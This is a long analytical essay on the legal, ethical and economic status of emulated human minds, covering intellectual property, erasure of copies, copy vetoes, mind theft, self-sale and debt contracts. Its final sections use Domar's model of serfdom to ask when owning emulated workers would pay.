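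A patent could cover a new method of scanning or of speeding up learning, but probably not the emulated mind itself. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA is not patentable even after someone isolates it, and since 2011 a federal statute has barred patents on claims "encompassing a human organism". A lawyer might argue that software isn't an organism, but would then have to explain what had been invented, since the aim was to reproduce something that already existed. The twenty-year patent term was also designed for human inventors and competitors, and would last twenty thousand subjective years for a copy running at a thousand times human speed.

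Trade secret law protects valuable information as long as its holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret. A firm could keep its template secure, but every copy it sends out to work has the same knowledge. A copy who resigns takes that knowledge with her, and courts generally let departing workers keep their ordinary skills.

### Whether erasing data could mean killing someone

Data protection law looks more promising because it gives rights to the person whom the data describe. According to *Personhood* (2017), a law article, European law ties those rights to a living natural person. A destructive scan would kill the accountant and so end her protection just as the firm acquired its most complete record of her. If the emulation counted as a living natural person, it would have those rights itself and could demand access to its own file. It could perhaps also move the file to another company,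 which for an emulation is close to a right to quit.

European law also gives people a right to have their data erased. Suppose a later method scans the accountant without killing her, and she changes her mind. If nobody has run a copy, deleting the scan harms no one. If a copy has been running for six months, she is asking the firm to end a mind that has six months of its own memories and probably wants to live. All of the copy's data relate to her, so the right as worded could cover them, but they also relate to the copy.

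British fertility law has dealt with a similar conflict. Natallie Evans wanted to use embryos she had created with her former partner, which were her last chance of having a genetic child. He withdrew his consent, which the law allowed either of them to do until the embryos were implanted, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld that rule in 2007. A legislature could draw the same kind of line for scans, letting the volunteer withdraw until somebody started a copy. After that, only the copy could ask to be erased.

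Two copies of an emulated mind are interchangeable only at the moment of copying. After six months, erasing one destroys memories that no other copy has. Some people would say that erasing a copy is not killing if others remain. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, raises this question in its account of Sandberg's work and quotes his view that anyone forbidden to pull the plug on a biological human must not do it to the emulation either. Orion's Arm, a fictional world with many authors, includes a legal system in which rights belong to the whole copy family, so illegally erasing one member is only vandalism. Under that rule, a family could erase a member who disagreed with the rest.

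### Why investors would want to control copying

Investors would have a reason to restrict copying even if none of them wanted to own anybody. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how a firm might improve an emulation by teaching thousands or millions of copies with different methods, testing them, building the next template from the most successful, and deleting the rest. The firm then has to recover the cost. But if the improved emulation copies itself as often as it can, competition among the copies lowers their wage to the cost of running them, and their employers get nearly all the benefit.

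Suppose the research costs $100 million and raises an emulation's output by a fifth, and an emulation costs a dollar an hour to run. If the firm limits copying, it can charge up to $1.20 for an hour of the improved labour and keep 20 cents. It breaks even after 500 million hours, or 100,000 copies working 5,000 hours each. With unlimited copying, the price of an improved hour falls to a dollar, and the firm recovers nothing. A lender who pays for training has the same problem, because a copy can repay the loan only out of wages above its running cost. So debt, which Hanson offers as a substitute for slavery, also depends on a limit to copying when the training is expensive and every copy inherits it.

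Shulman thinks patents and copyright could help but that the ethical and practical difficulties would be great. The temptation to pirate emulations would also be stronger than for any program on sale today, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than software. He describes an alternative that doesn't depend on courts, which he calls a superorganism. This is a family of copies who share the same stable values and care more about the family's aims than about their own survival. Such a family could limit its own numbers and keep the profit. An ordinary family of 100,000 copies would find this hard if the price were well above cost, because each member could gain by selling one unauthorised copy of itself, and a single defector would be enough to make the price collapse. Superorganisms avoid this partly because their members agree to be deleted before their values drift.

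This requires a restraint on copies who leave, because each could start a rival business by duplicating itself. The restraint would resemble a non-compete clause that never expired. The investor would not need to control a copy's pain, hours or choice of employer.

### The right to refuse a copy

A copy veto would give an emulation the right to refuse to be copied. Hanson writes that emulations with this right feel stronger ownership of their existence. Before approving a copy, an emulation can ask about the job, the location and the friends the copy would have, and the copy then wakes up remembering that it agreed. The copy has more reason than a human baby does to regard its life as its own idea, though it did not choose that life in the ordinary sense. Nobody can test whether this feeling would last if the work turned out to be dull.

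Saved states make the veto easier to defeat. Hanson supposes that someone could wake an archived copy to consider a new offer, and that a copy who declined might be retired or ended, as it had previously agreed. The veto gives a copy very little protection if using it can end the copy's life. It also fails if each saved state can consent only for itself, because a firm with a thousand templates of the accountant needs just one to agree. To work, the veto would have to let the family refuse on behalf of all its members, but then a copy who wanted a twin would need the family's permission.

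An emulation's veto over new copies is compatible with the investor's need for control, because both are powers to refuse. A law could require consent from the emulation and from whoever paid for its training before anyone starts another copy. How far the emulation's consent can bind the new copy is a separate question.

### Mind theft and the defences against it

A scan could also be copied without consent. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who obtained one copy of an upload could make millions more, hide them and torture them into working. The thief's main limit would be hardware, since the file can be loaded any number of times. Hanson also wrote on Overcoming Bias that, if slavery were legal, one productive enslaved emulation could supply the copies for a whole slave sector.

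The thief would still have to pay running costs. If ordinary emulated labour sells for little more than that, a stolen copy of an ordinary worker earns little unless the thief can force more work out of it. The valuable targets are minds with costly training whose makers restrict copying, so the licensing problem also creates most of the market for stolen workers. Thieves may also have motives that don't depend on wages, since Hanson's list of what emulations fear from mind theft includes torture and exposed secrets as well as slavery and lost investments. A thief who wanted the passwords of the accountant's clients would need to run her only once.

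Hanson's 1994 essay proposes some defences against theft. Uploads might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct on command or if someone broke in. They might also refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography. But an upload with such a skull would need a backup elsewhere, which could also be stolen. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Saving that often would protect them from accidents but give thieves more chances to steal a copy.

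The size of a saved state might make theft harder for a while. If it were as large as the model's one to three petabytes of memory, sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take between one and three days, long enough for a careful operator to notice. A thief who physically took the drives would avoid this delay.

Hanson expects a few emulations to give up on defence and let anyone copy them. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), a short story written as a user guide, imagines how this would work. A man whose brain was frozen in 2028 offers his scan as a free download, because more copies make it less likely that he will ever be completely erased. Users must keep his debts reasonable, refrain from torture, and let him contact an outside body such as the government of Canada. Because anyone can download the scan, it is no longer scarce enough to be worth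 stealing, but a sadist could still download it and ignore the conditions.

Existing law offers poor remedies to emulations that are stolen. If an emulation is legally property, the injured party is its owner, and American copyright law, where it applies, allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. Such an order would erase the emulations that needed rescuing. Kidnapping law would free them only if they were legally persons.

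### A licence for one copy for one year

The accountant might try to avoid all this by signing a simple contract before her scan that sells a firm the right to run "one copy for one year". She wants money for her children but does not want ten thousand versions of herself at work.

A firm can easily get around a limit of one copy. It can save the copy's state on a good morning, start from that state for each short task, and stop the copy when the task is done. Only one copy runs at a time, but hundreds may live and end within a week. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, because every worker is always at her peak. To prevent it, the licence would have to limit the number of starts as well as the number of copies, with an exception for recovering from a crash.

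A one-year licence is also ambiguous. If it means a calendar year, a copy run at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years, longer than the few subjective centuries within which Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete. If it means a year of the copy's own time, a firm could run the copy so slowly that the year took decades. The licence needs to limit both calendar time and the copy's own time, and a limit on speed would help.

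If the firm deletes the copy when the year ends, it has arguably killed someone under a contract that the victim remembers signing. It could instead retire the copy to a thousandth of human speed, for about $10 a year if a year at full speed costs $10,000. But somebody has to pay that indefinitely, and a firm can go out of business. The fictional LoadBear licence is less demanding. It recommends that a user who has finished with LoadBear pause him, store the file or send it to a third party, and stop charging interest on his debt in the meantime.

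The year's training is also in dispute, because the final copy combines the accountant with what the firm taught her, and each side will say that the file is mostly theirs. If the licence covers only copies "of the accountant", the firm may edit one until it can claim that the copy is somebody else. LoadBear's terms address this by treating any version too altered to be him as a derivative work that still needs a LoadBear's permission. That works in the story, where a mind can be copyrighted, but it might not work in an American court.

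The same weakness affects the whole licence, because a contract binds only the parties who signed it. If the firm breaks the terms and someone finds out, the accountant's estate can sue for damages. But the estate has no contract with a thief who takes the file, or with someone who buys it from a creditor without the conditions attached. The estate could enforce a copyright against either of them, but the accountant probably has none.

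## Can people sign away the freedom of their own copies?

The accountant's licence limited what a firm could do with her copies, but she could also sign a contract that gave a firm more power over them. Suppose she is an emulation, and a firm offers her $100,000 to make one copy. She keeps the money and her present life. The copy must work for the firm, obey its orders and never leave. Anyone who defends this contract has to show that people may sell their own freedom, and that the copy's freedom was hers to sell.

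### Selling yourself

Courts in most countries would now refuse to enforce a slavery contract, but such contracts have had respectable defenders. David Ellerman's *Inalienable Rights* collects the precedents. Under Roman law, a free person over twenty could become a slave by letting someone sell him and taking a share of the price. John Locke rejected any contract that gave a master absolute power over a servant's life, but accepted that people could sell themselves into what he called "drudgery". William Blackstone, whose commentaries shaped English and American law, compared a lifelong duty of service to an apprenticeship that never ended. In the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws that let a free Black person choose to become a slave.

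Locke also thought that a man who had forfeited his life by a crime could be made to serve instead of being killed, which Ellerman (2024) likens to a plea bargain. A scanning firm could adapt this argument by pointing out that a dying volunteer's emulation would otherwise never have lived.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defends letting adults make their own mistakes, but not letting them sell themselves into slavery. He argues that we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that the person finds it desirable, or at least endurable. A man who sells himself gives up every later choice, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Once he is bound, his staying is no longer evidence that slavery suits him.

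The part about giving up later choices is open to challenge, because people make other choices that end all their later ones. Suicide is one, and many who would legalise it would not legalise slavery. The part about evidence is stronger because it depends only on the fact that people change their minds, not on any theory about how much freedom a person should have over a lifetime.

Robert Nozick took the other side in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, and answered, "I believe that it would." The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) denies that his theory permits this, because he treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person. That reading is hard to reconcile with his own words. Layman, in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, reports that Nozick later said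 the position had never convinced him but that he couldn't see how to avoid it. Layman avoids that conclusion by basing self-ownership on a person's continuing creation of his own life, which slavery would stop, but he concedes that Nozick's premises don't require this basis.

Walter Block's *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* (2003) makes the most persuasive case for enforcing slavery contracts. In its example, a poor man's child is dying, the cure costs $1 million, and a rich man will pay for it if the father becomes his slave, which the father is willing to do. But if the law will not return runaways, the rich man knows that the father can leave the next day, so he doesn't pay and the child dies. Block is right that the ban can do harm, but he doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit, since a law that let this father sell himself would also let creditors demand the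 same from people with less urgent needs.

Block's main opponent, fellow libertarian Murray Rothbard, argues in *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts* that courts should enforce a contract only when breaking it amounts to keeping someone else's property. People can hand over a car or a sum of money, but they can't hand over control of their own minds and bodies, because they keep that control whatever they sign. So a man who takes $1 million for a lifetime of obedience may quit whenever he likes, but must return the money with interest.

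Block answers that the state can imprison a man who keeps his will, and that a slave owner likewise needs only power over the body. He adds that a lobotomy, or some future pill, might let a man give up his will. These are good replies to the claim that slavery contracts are impossible. They are weaker against Rothbard's refund rule, which returns the buyer's money but doesn't give him ownership of the seller. Stephan Kinsella, in *Interview with Walter Block on Voluntary Slavery*, instead disputes Block's assumption that whoever owns a thing must be able to sell it.

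Ellerman objects to such contracts on grounds of responsibility. In *Inalienable Rights: Part I*, an online summary of his theory, he says that a person who signs one agrees to take the legal role of a non-person but remains a person. If his master orders him to rob a bank and he does it, a court will try him as a responsible adult, as the court was ready to try Amy for stealing mail. The contract therefore depends on a fiction that the law drops as soon as the slave commits a crime. Ellerman thinks this reasoning also rules out ordinary employment, since an employee remains responsible for what he does at work. Most people won't want to go that far. They could still accept the argument against contracts that take away every power to refuse, without applying it to jobs that people can quit.

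### Whose freedom it is

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the criminal law should never stop an adult from doing something merely because it will harm him, if his choice is voluntary enough. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, by Richard Arneson (2005), quotes his reason, which is that the life a rash person threatens "is after all his life". This reason may cover Block's father, who would serve the sentence himself, but it covers the accountant only if her copy's life is her own.

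Mill held that a person "ought not to be free to do as he likes in acting for another" by claiming that the other's affairs are his own. He had husbands and fathers in mind, and complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him. Block uses a related principle from Locke, that nobody can transfer more power than he has, to explain why a slave's owner could not order him to kill. By that principle, the accountant can't sell a freedom that belongs to someone else. So even Block, the writer most willing to enforce slave contracts, can support enforcing the accountant's contract only if the copy is the person who signed it.

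Whether she is depends on what makes someone the same person over time. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sets out the main answers. On biological views, a person survives only as long as her brain or body does, so a contract that the accountant signed before her scan would bind no emulation. These views are less helpful for a contract signed by an emulation, which has no living body.

Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The emulation that keeps running on the original machine is presumably closer than a copy started elsewhere, so the copy would be someone new and the signature would not bind her. But if the firm erased the original a moment after the copying, the copy would become the closest continuer. The firm could therefore bind the copy by killing the original. Nozick, who held that people may sell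 themselves, later developed a theory of this type, so by his own theory the sale would not bind a copy whose original was still running.

Psychological theories of identity look at memories, intentions and character, and both emulations inherit all of these from the signer. Yet they can't both be identical to the signer, because they would then be identical to each other, and within a day they have different experiences. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Relation R can hold between one person and two successors.

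This gives the firm its best argument. If R is what matters, both emulations are related to the woman who signed in the same way that she was related to herself the day before. She understood the terms, and each emulation remembers accepting them. Before the copying she had to be ready to wake up in either place, so the contract resembles a fair lottery in which one ticket brings $100,000 and the other a life of service. On this argument, the emulation who has to serve can't cancel the contract by saying that somebody else signed it.

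This argument has problems. Connectedness weakens as memories fade and character changes, and Parfit thought the force of a past commitment might weaken too. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through twenty years of such change in about a week. Parfit also argued that if my distant future self is related to me much as another person is, I should not do to her what I may not do to other people. On that view, the same relation that might make the signature binding would make it wrong to sign.

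The third problem is that R can carry over only the contract the accountant made. If the copy counts as the signer, the contract is a self-sale, and Mill, Rothbard and almost every court would refuse to enforce it. If the copy is someone else, the accountant has sold another person. The firm wins only if the judge agrees with Block about slavery and also counts the copy as the signer.

A judge might notice that the firm uses the copy's past selectively. Chalmers imagines a man named Dave whose brain is uploaded without being destroyed, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. He finds it natural that the biological Dave should keep Dave's possessions and friends, and that the digital one, though it presumably has some rights, should not have the same claims. The accountant's contract likewise lets her, not the copy, keep her money and home. If the copy isn't enough like her to share the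 $100,000, it would be odd to decide that it is enough like her to owe the work.

Rothbard's refund rule gives a better result here than in the case he devised it for. If the copy quits, she owes the firm nothing, because the original was the one paid. The firm would have to recover the payment from the original, who would then have good reason not to promise other people's work.

### Children, soldiers and later selves

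Parents are in the closest position to the accountant's, because they also make decisions for people who don't exist yet. Rothbard cites Jean-Jacques Rousseau's view that even if a man can give away his own freedom, he can't give away his children's. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who agree to conceive a child for a slaveholder in return for $50,000. The child can't say the deal made him worse off, because without it he would never have been born. Nearly everyone still thinks the parents wronged him. So it isn't enough for the accountant's firm to show that the copy would rather exist than not.

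Unlike Kavka's child, the copy remembers agreeing. But she remembers a decision made by someone who expected one of her successors to get the money. Mill held that it is a crime to create a being without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". His test would rule out copies made for torture but allow a copy with a dull job that she could leave.

Military service is a harder comparison, because countries do punish volunteers who desert. Rothbard thinks they shouldn't, since enlistment is a mere promise, while Block thinks they may, since the soldier knew the penalty and his pay reflected it. Even if Block is right, his argument concerns a recruit who signs for himself. During the American Civil War, a drafted Northerner could hire a substitute, but the substitute had to enlist in his own name. Letting people sign for their copies would be more like letting a recruit enlist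 his twin.

Parfit describes a case in which an earlier self seems entitled to bind a later one. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. When he later changes his mind, she may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she promised. The case makes it plausible that a promise can outlast the values behind it. But the document takes only the older man's land, and he remains free to leave and earn a living.

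Mill cites the Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal service should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill thought this too simple, because other people may have built their plans on the promise. He was still inclined to leave people legally free to withdraw from almost any agreement that didn't concern money.

### Borrowing the price of your own brain

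Hanson bases his proposal mainly on agreements about money. In his 1994 scenario, nobody signs away a copy's freedom, and the copy owes only the price of its new brain and body.

Suppose the hardware costs $30,000, lasts ten years, and is bought with a ten-year loan at 10 percent interest. The loan payments are about $4,900 a year. Power, cooling and other supplies cost another $5,000, so running the copy costs about $9,900 a year. About half of that is for hardware, as Hanson estimates. These prices are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

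| Yearly wage | Left for the lender | Time to repay $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $10,000 | 3.7 years |
| $12,000 | $7,000 | 5.9 years |
| $9,900 | $4,900 | 9.9 years |
| $9,000 | $4,000 | 14.5 years |
| $8,000 | $3,000 | never; the debt stays at $30,000 |
| $7,000 | $2,000 | never; the debt reaches $45,900 after ten years |

At a wage of $12,000 this is a reasonable bargain, because the copy owns her hardware after six years and can use it for another four. But Hanson expects wages to fall to about the running cost. At that wage, she finishes paying for the hardware just as it wears out and has to borrow again, so she is always in debt even though nobody has cheated her and she has never missed a payment.

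A fall in the price of hardware makes her position worse. Suppose she borrows when wages are $12,000 and pays $7,000 a year for two years, which brings her debt down to $21,600. Then the price of new hardware drops to $10,000. New copies can now get by on about $6,600 a year, and competition pushes wages down to that. This leaves her about $1,600 a year for the lender, less than the $2,160 interest, so her debt grows. By the time her hardware wears out, she owes about $27,700 and needs another $10,000 to replace it. A new copy of the same woman, doing the same job, starts out owing only $10,000.

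The original didn't have to intend any of this. She may have judged correctly that the copy's life would be worth living at a wage of $12,000. She could also have known, if she had read Hanson, that other emulations would reason the same way until the wage fell.

Lenders would also see the danger and might charge more for it, which would make the debts grow faster. Hanson suggests in a footnote that the arrangement might share risk, more like a joint investment than a loan. Taking a fixed percentage of the whole wage would not protect the copy enough. If the lender took 58 percent, which is the share $7,000 represents at the higher wage, the copy would have about $2,800 left after the fall and couldn't pay for her power. The lender would have to take a share of what remained after supplies, and only for a set number of years. The copy would then be free at the end of the term whatever happened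 to wages.

### Indenture, debt bondage and peonage

Indentured servants had a term of this kind, commonly four to seven years of labour in return for a voyage to colonial America that they couldn't afford. Masters could sell the remaining years to each other, and colonial courts sent runaways back and lengthened their terms. The system was harsh, but the servant owed time, so a fall in wages was the master's loss and didn't postpone the servant's freedom. The copy who borrowed at $12,000 would have been better off with a six-year indenture than with her loan, as long as her master had to keep her running and the contract measured the six years in her own time.

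Money debts have often lasted much longer. According to Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, about 0.3 percent of the world's population is in slavery today, mostly in debt bondage. Under the supplementary convention of 1956, debt bondage arises when a debtor pledges his own services, or those of someone under his control, as security, and either the value of the work doesn't go towards the debt or the contract sets no limit on the work. The phrase about someone under the debtor's control fits an original who pledges her copy's labour. But the definition doesn't clearly cover Hanson's copy, even if she can never finish paying, because she pledges only money and may choose her own job.

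American law also distinguishes between owing a debt and being forced to work it off. In 1867 Congress banned peonage, which is compulsory work to pay off a debt. In the leading case, Alonzo Bailey, an Alabama farm worker, took a $15 advance on a year's contract at $12 a month and left after little more than a month. Alabama treated leaving without repaying as evidence of fraud, and convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1911, because a state can't use its criminal law to make a man work off a debt. His employer could still sue him for the $15.

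Rothbard notes that American courts won't order anyone to do a job, whatever their contract says, except in the armed forces. But if an engineer breaks a five-year contract, the courts may forbid him to work for a similar employer until the five years are up, which Rothbard calls one step removed from slavery. A human engineer can live on savings or drive a taxi in the meantime, but an indebted copy on a subsistence wage has no savings, and she can't pay for the power she runs on if she can't work at the trade she knows.

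Repossession would give the lender more direct power over the copy. When a borrower stops paying for a car, the lender can usually take it. If the same rule applied to the copy's hardware, a court that would never order her to work could still let the lender remove the machine she thinks with. Rothbard's theory has no good solution to this problem. Under it, no one can own her will, but she must return property she hasn't paid for, and here that property is her brain. Rothbard also rejects bankruptcy, because he thinks cancelling a debt robs the creditor, and would let courts take the debtor's future income until the debt was paid. Under his rules, the copy in the example would be legally free but would work for her creditor for as long as she ran.

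Ordinary bankruptcy would solve most of the problem. The court would cancel the old debt, the lender would take back the hardware, and the copy would carry her saved state to a rented machine, where she could live on the current wage like anyone else. The law would need to guarantee her time to move. Lenders would respond by charging more or lending less, so fewer copies would start work. That seems an acceptable tradeoff, because those who did would have some way out of a bad loan.

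### Workers chosen because they agree

An investor might not need a binding contract if he could find people who would never want to leave. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death", Bostrom doubts that it matters much whether working digital minds are slaves or free. He argues that even if regulation raised free workers' pay above subsistence, investors would profit most by copying compliant workers who would willingly accept subsistence pay. With careful selection, and perhaps some changes to their code, these workers might even choose to return anything above subsistence to their owners. For emulations, he thinks investors could achieve much of this just by selecting from existing human personalities.

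Selection alone doesn't make this consent fake. Armies and monasteries also pick people who want to join, and few people would call a monk's vows empty because the abbot turned away applicants who disliked silence. The compliant worker's values are her own, and the investor merely found them. But if engineers change the accountant's code until she agrees, her agreement is weak evidence of what she wanted. An owner could also ask the same saved state again and again until it agreed, which is closer to coercion.

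Selection destroys the usual connection between consent and decent terms. An employer who offers humans a bad job has trouble filling it and has to improve the offer. But suppose a firm scans a thousand people, finds three who would accept a lifetime of service at subsistence, and makes a million copies of them. Every one of its workers has consented to terms that the other 997 people refused. This consent is good evidence that the life suits those three people, but it isn't evidence of whether the terms are fair.

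Signing away the freedom of one's copies also affects people who never consented. A million willing workers set the wage for everyone who competes with them. Mill thought that having many children in an overpopulated country was "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour", because the children's competition would lower wages. He accepted laws restricting marriage among people who couldn't support a family. By that reasoning, a state could restrict the copying of very compliant workers without claiming that anyone had deceived them.

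If the workers are content, a legal right to quit costs the firm almost nothing. The superorganisms that Shulman describes do not need binding contracts, because their members would not want to break them. He compares them to a soldier who would give her life for her country a hundred million times over, as long as other copies could take up her projects. Such a copy still consents when she has to act. A clause that prevents a worker from leaving matters only after she has changed her mind, when she no longer gives the consent for which the firm selected her.

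## When owning a worker pays better than hiring one

A legal right to keep workers who want to leave is valuable only if keeping them costs less than hiring others. The economist Evsey Domar used this comparison in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) to explain why serfdom developed in some places and died out in others. Hanson uses the same reasoning when he predicts that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning emulations.

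### Free land and unfree peasants

Domar's main example was Russia. Muscovy spent much of the sixteenth century at war, and the government couldn't support its soldiers out of taxes. It gave them land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But in 1552 Russia began to conquer the Volga valley, which had better soil, and peasants moved there in large numbers. Landowners competed for those who stayed. Ordinary soldiers lost their workers to the great magnates, who could offer peasants privileges and protection. In response, the government gradually restricted the peasants' right to move. According to Domar, Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later.

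Domar's explanation is that land earns its owner very little when it is plentiful. A peasant who can start his own farm won't work for a landlord unless he gets about as much as he would make by himself, which leaves the landlord almost nothing. A landlord who can stop the peasant from leaving can take everything above what the peasant needs to live on. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so few people there could live off an estate. The South had free land and planters, and its field workers were slaves.

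In a crowded country the incentives are reversed. When the population grows on a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest, and wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble, so owning people becomes, in Domar's word, "pointless", and the landowner can live on rent instead. Domar thought this fitted Western Europe around 1300, when serfdom was in decline and England had many landless men and too little pasture. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, quotes a summary of the argument by the economist Paul Krugman, who writes that by then serfdom "had withered away from lack of interest".

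Emulations would make labour more plentiful than it was for any medieval landlord. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery called a world of emulations the Domar model "pushed to the point of absurdity". In this comparison, computer hardware takes the place of land, and its owners can collect rent from free workers without owning them.

### The puzzle of the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 killed a large part of the population and left the survivors with plenty of land. By Domar's reasoning, landlords should have wanted serfdom back, but in the West it continued to disappear. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" here. He suggested that English landlords were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants would have been glad to attract peasants from other estates. He also considered whether landlords had turned to sheep, which need a lot of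 land and few workers, but found that legal exports of English wool fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

Krugman raises the same problem in another passage of his essay, reproduced on the blog Observational Epidemiology (2011), where he asks why landlords failed to restore serfdom after 1348 and why indentured servitude hasn't come back in modern times. The absence of indentured servitude is harder to explain under the theory, because wages in rich countries are now many times what it costs to keep a worker alive.

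Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, set out the historians' case against Domar. Michael Postan had argued that scarce labour helped free the English serfs, because after the plague they could find vacant farms or work in towns and their lords had to demand less of them. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that the plague left more land per worker all over Europe, yet serfdom declined in some countries and intensified in others. He concluded that class struggle decided the outcome and that the supply of labour explained nothing.

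Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky found a way to reconcile the two sides in 2011. In their model, scarce labour makes a worker's output more valuable, so a landlord gains more by forcing him to work. But scarcity also raises what the worker could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less effective. Serfdom would therefore weaken where peasants had somewhere to go, such as the larger and freer towns of Western Europe, and tighten where they didn't.

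Klein and Ogilvie tested this on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a 1757 tax register that recorded how much land each village had and how many days of work it owed its lord. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed about 27 days a week. After allowing for the size and location of the village, the towns nearby and the type of landlord, Klein and Ogilvie found that villages with more land per household owed more labour. In three-quarters of the villages, 10 percent more land per household went with about 2 to 3.4 percent more days of human labour. When they also counted the work of draught animals, the increase was 5 to 10 percent in most villages. The increase disappeared only where labour was so scarce that serfs needed nearly all their time to feed themselves.

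The same government enforced the lords' rights in all of these villages. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the study can't show whether plentiful labour leads a government to give up serfdom. Some other factor may also have given certain villages both more land and heavier duties.

*Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) comes closer to an experiment. Three plagues struck Estonia between 1601 and 1712, and the last killed an estimated 57 percent of the population. Deaths varied enormously between neighbouring manors, and within a county Raster could not predict them from soil, roads or earlier labour duties. After each plague, manors that had lost a larger share of their people demanded more work for the same amount of land. After the last one, a manor with losses one standard deviation higher demanded about 8 percent more on a simple comparison. When Raster used recorded deaths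 to isolate the effect of the plague, the difference was about 20 percent, but that estimate is imprecise. After the two earlier plagues, the difference was only 2 or 3 percent. Estonian lords controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways, so the survivors had few alternatives.

These results support a narrower claim than Domar's, that scarce labour leads to more coercion where employers have the power to hold workers and the workers have nowhere else to go. Whether employers get that power is a political question. Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, argues that serfdom was against the interests of rulers, and that nobles could impose it only where rulers had few other ways to pay for war. This is consistent with Domar's view, since he treated the government's decision as something his model couldn't explain. He also noted that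 serfdom could outlast the scarcity that had made it profitable.

### The owner's arithmetic

A simple formula captures Domar's comparison. Let w be the yearly wage of a free worker, c the running cost, and m what the owner spends each year on monitoring. Let s be the output of an owned worker relative to a free one, so that s = 0.7 means she does 70 percent as much. If competition pays free workers the value of what they produce, an owned worker's output is worth s times w, and

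yearly profit = s × w − c − m.

Suppose a copy of the accountant costs $10 a year to run and another $10 to monitor, and she does 70 percent of the work she would do if she were free. When free accountants earn $100 a year, her work is worth $70 and her owner makes $50. At a wage of $40, her work is worth $28 and he makes $8. At $12, it is worth $8.40 and he loses $11.60, while a free copy could still cover her running cost and have $2 left.

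Owning a worker is profitable only if free workers earn more than the break-even wage, (c + m) / s. Here that wage is $20 / 0.7, or about $28.57, which is nearly three times the running cost.

In Domar's equivalent version of the rule, an owner will free his slaves only if the extra output of free workers exceeds their extra cost, or Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws, where P is output, W is the cost of the worker, and f and s stand for free and slave. He counted supervision as part of the cost of a slave. If free output and the free wage are both w, the rule becomes w − s × w > w − (c + m), which is true exactly when s × w is less than c + m, meaning the owner is losing money.

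This is why slavery can survive even when it makes a country poorer. At a wage of $100, freeing the accountant raises her output from $70 to $100, but the gain goes to her and the owner loses $50. Russian landowners may have been in this position. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) found that farm productivity rose substantially after Russia freed its serfs in 1861, which suggests that s had been below 1.

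The formula also leaves out the price of the worker. Domar pointed out that in a well-organised slave market, a buyer pays roughly the present value of what the slave will earn him, so he makes little more than ordinary interest. The large gains go to whoever raises slaves for sale, because people can't have children fast enough to meet the demand. Emulations remove that limit, since the owner of a template can start a thousand workers almost for free. At a wage of $100, he makes $50 a year on each.

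But the wage would not stay at $100, because new copies would push it down to the lowest cost of supplying the work. Free copies can supply a year of standard work for $10, while owned copies cost at least $28.57 under the assumptions here. Once the wage falls below $28.57, owners begin to lose money while free workers continue to multiply, so free labour replaces slavery even without a law against it.

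A medieval lord who found his serfs unprofitable could free them and charge them rent. An owner of emulations has the quicker option of switching them off and renting the hardware to somebody else's workers. So if slavery ended because it stopped being profitable, many of the enslaved emulations might be switched off rather than freed.

The result is different if monitoring costs almost nothing and owned workers produce more than free ones. Suppose m is zero and s is 1.1. The break-even wage is then $9.09, which is less than the $10 that a free copy needs to keep running. Owners could profitably sell the work for $9.50, a price at which no free worker could pay for her hardware. Owned workers would take the whole market, however low wages fell. This happens whenever m is less than (s − 1) × c, so in this example monitoring would have to cost less than $1 a year.

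Hanson's prediction therefore depends both on low wages and on free workers being the cheaper source of labour. He thinks they would be cheaper in most complex jobs, where motivation matters. Caplan's forecast depends on docility bringing m close to zero without lowering s very much.

### How low wages would have to be

Hanson expects most emulations to fill jobs worth a few times their hardware cost. By his estimate of a factor of four, some wages could be as high as $40 if a copy costs $10 to run. The table shows what an owner would make each year at different wages, under three assumptions about the owned worker.

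| Owned worker | Break-even wage | Wage $100 | Wage $40 | Wage $20 | Wage $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does 70% as much, monitoring costs $10 | $28.57 | $50 | $8 | −$6 | −$11.60 |
| Does 90% as much, monitoring costs $2 | $13.33 | $78 | $24 | $6 | −$1.20 |
| Does 110% as much, monitoring costs nothing | $9.09 | $100 | $34 | $12 | $3.20 |

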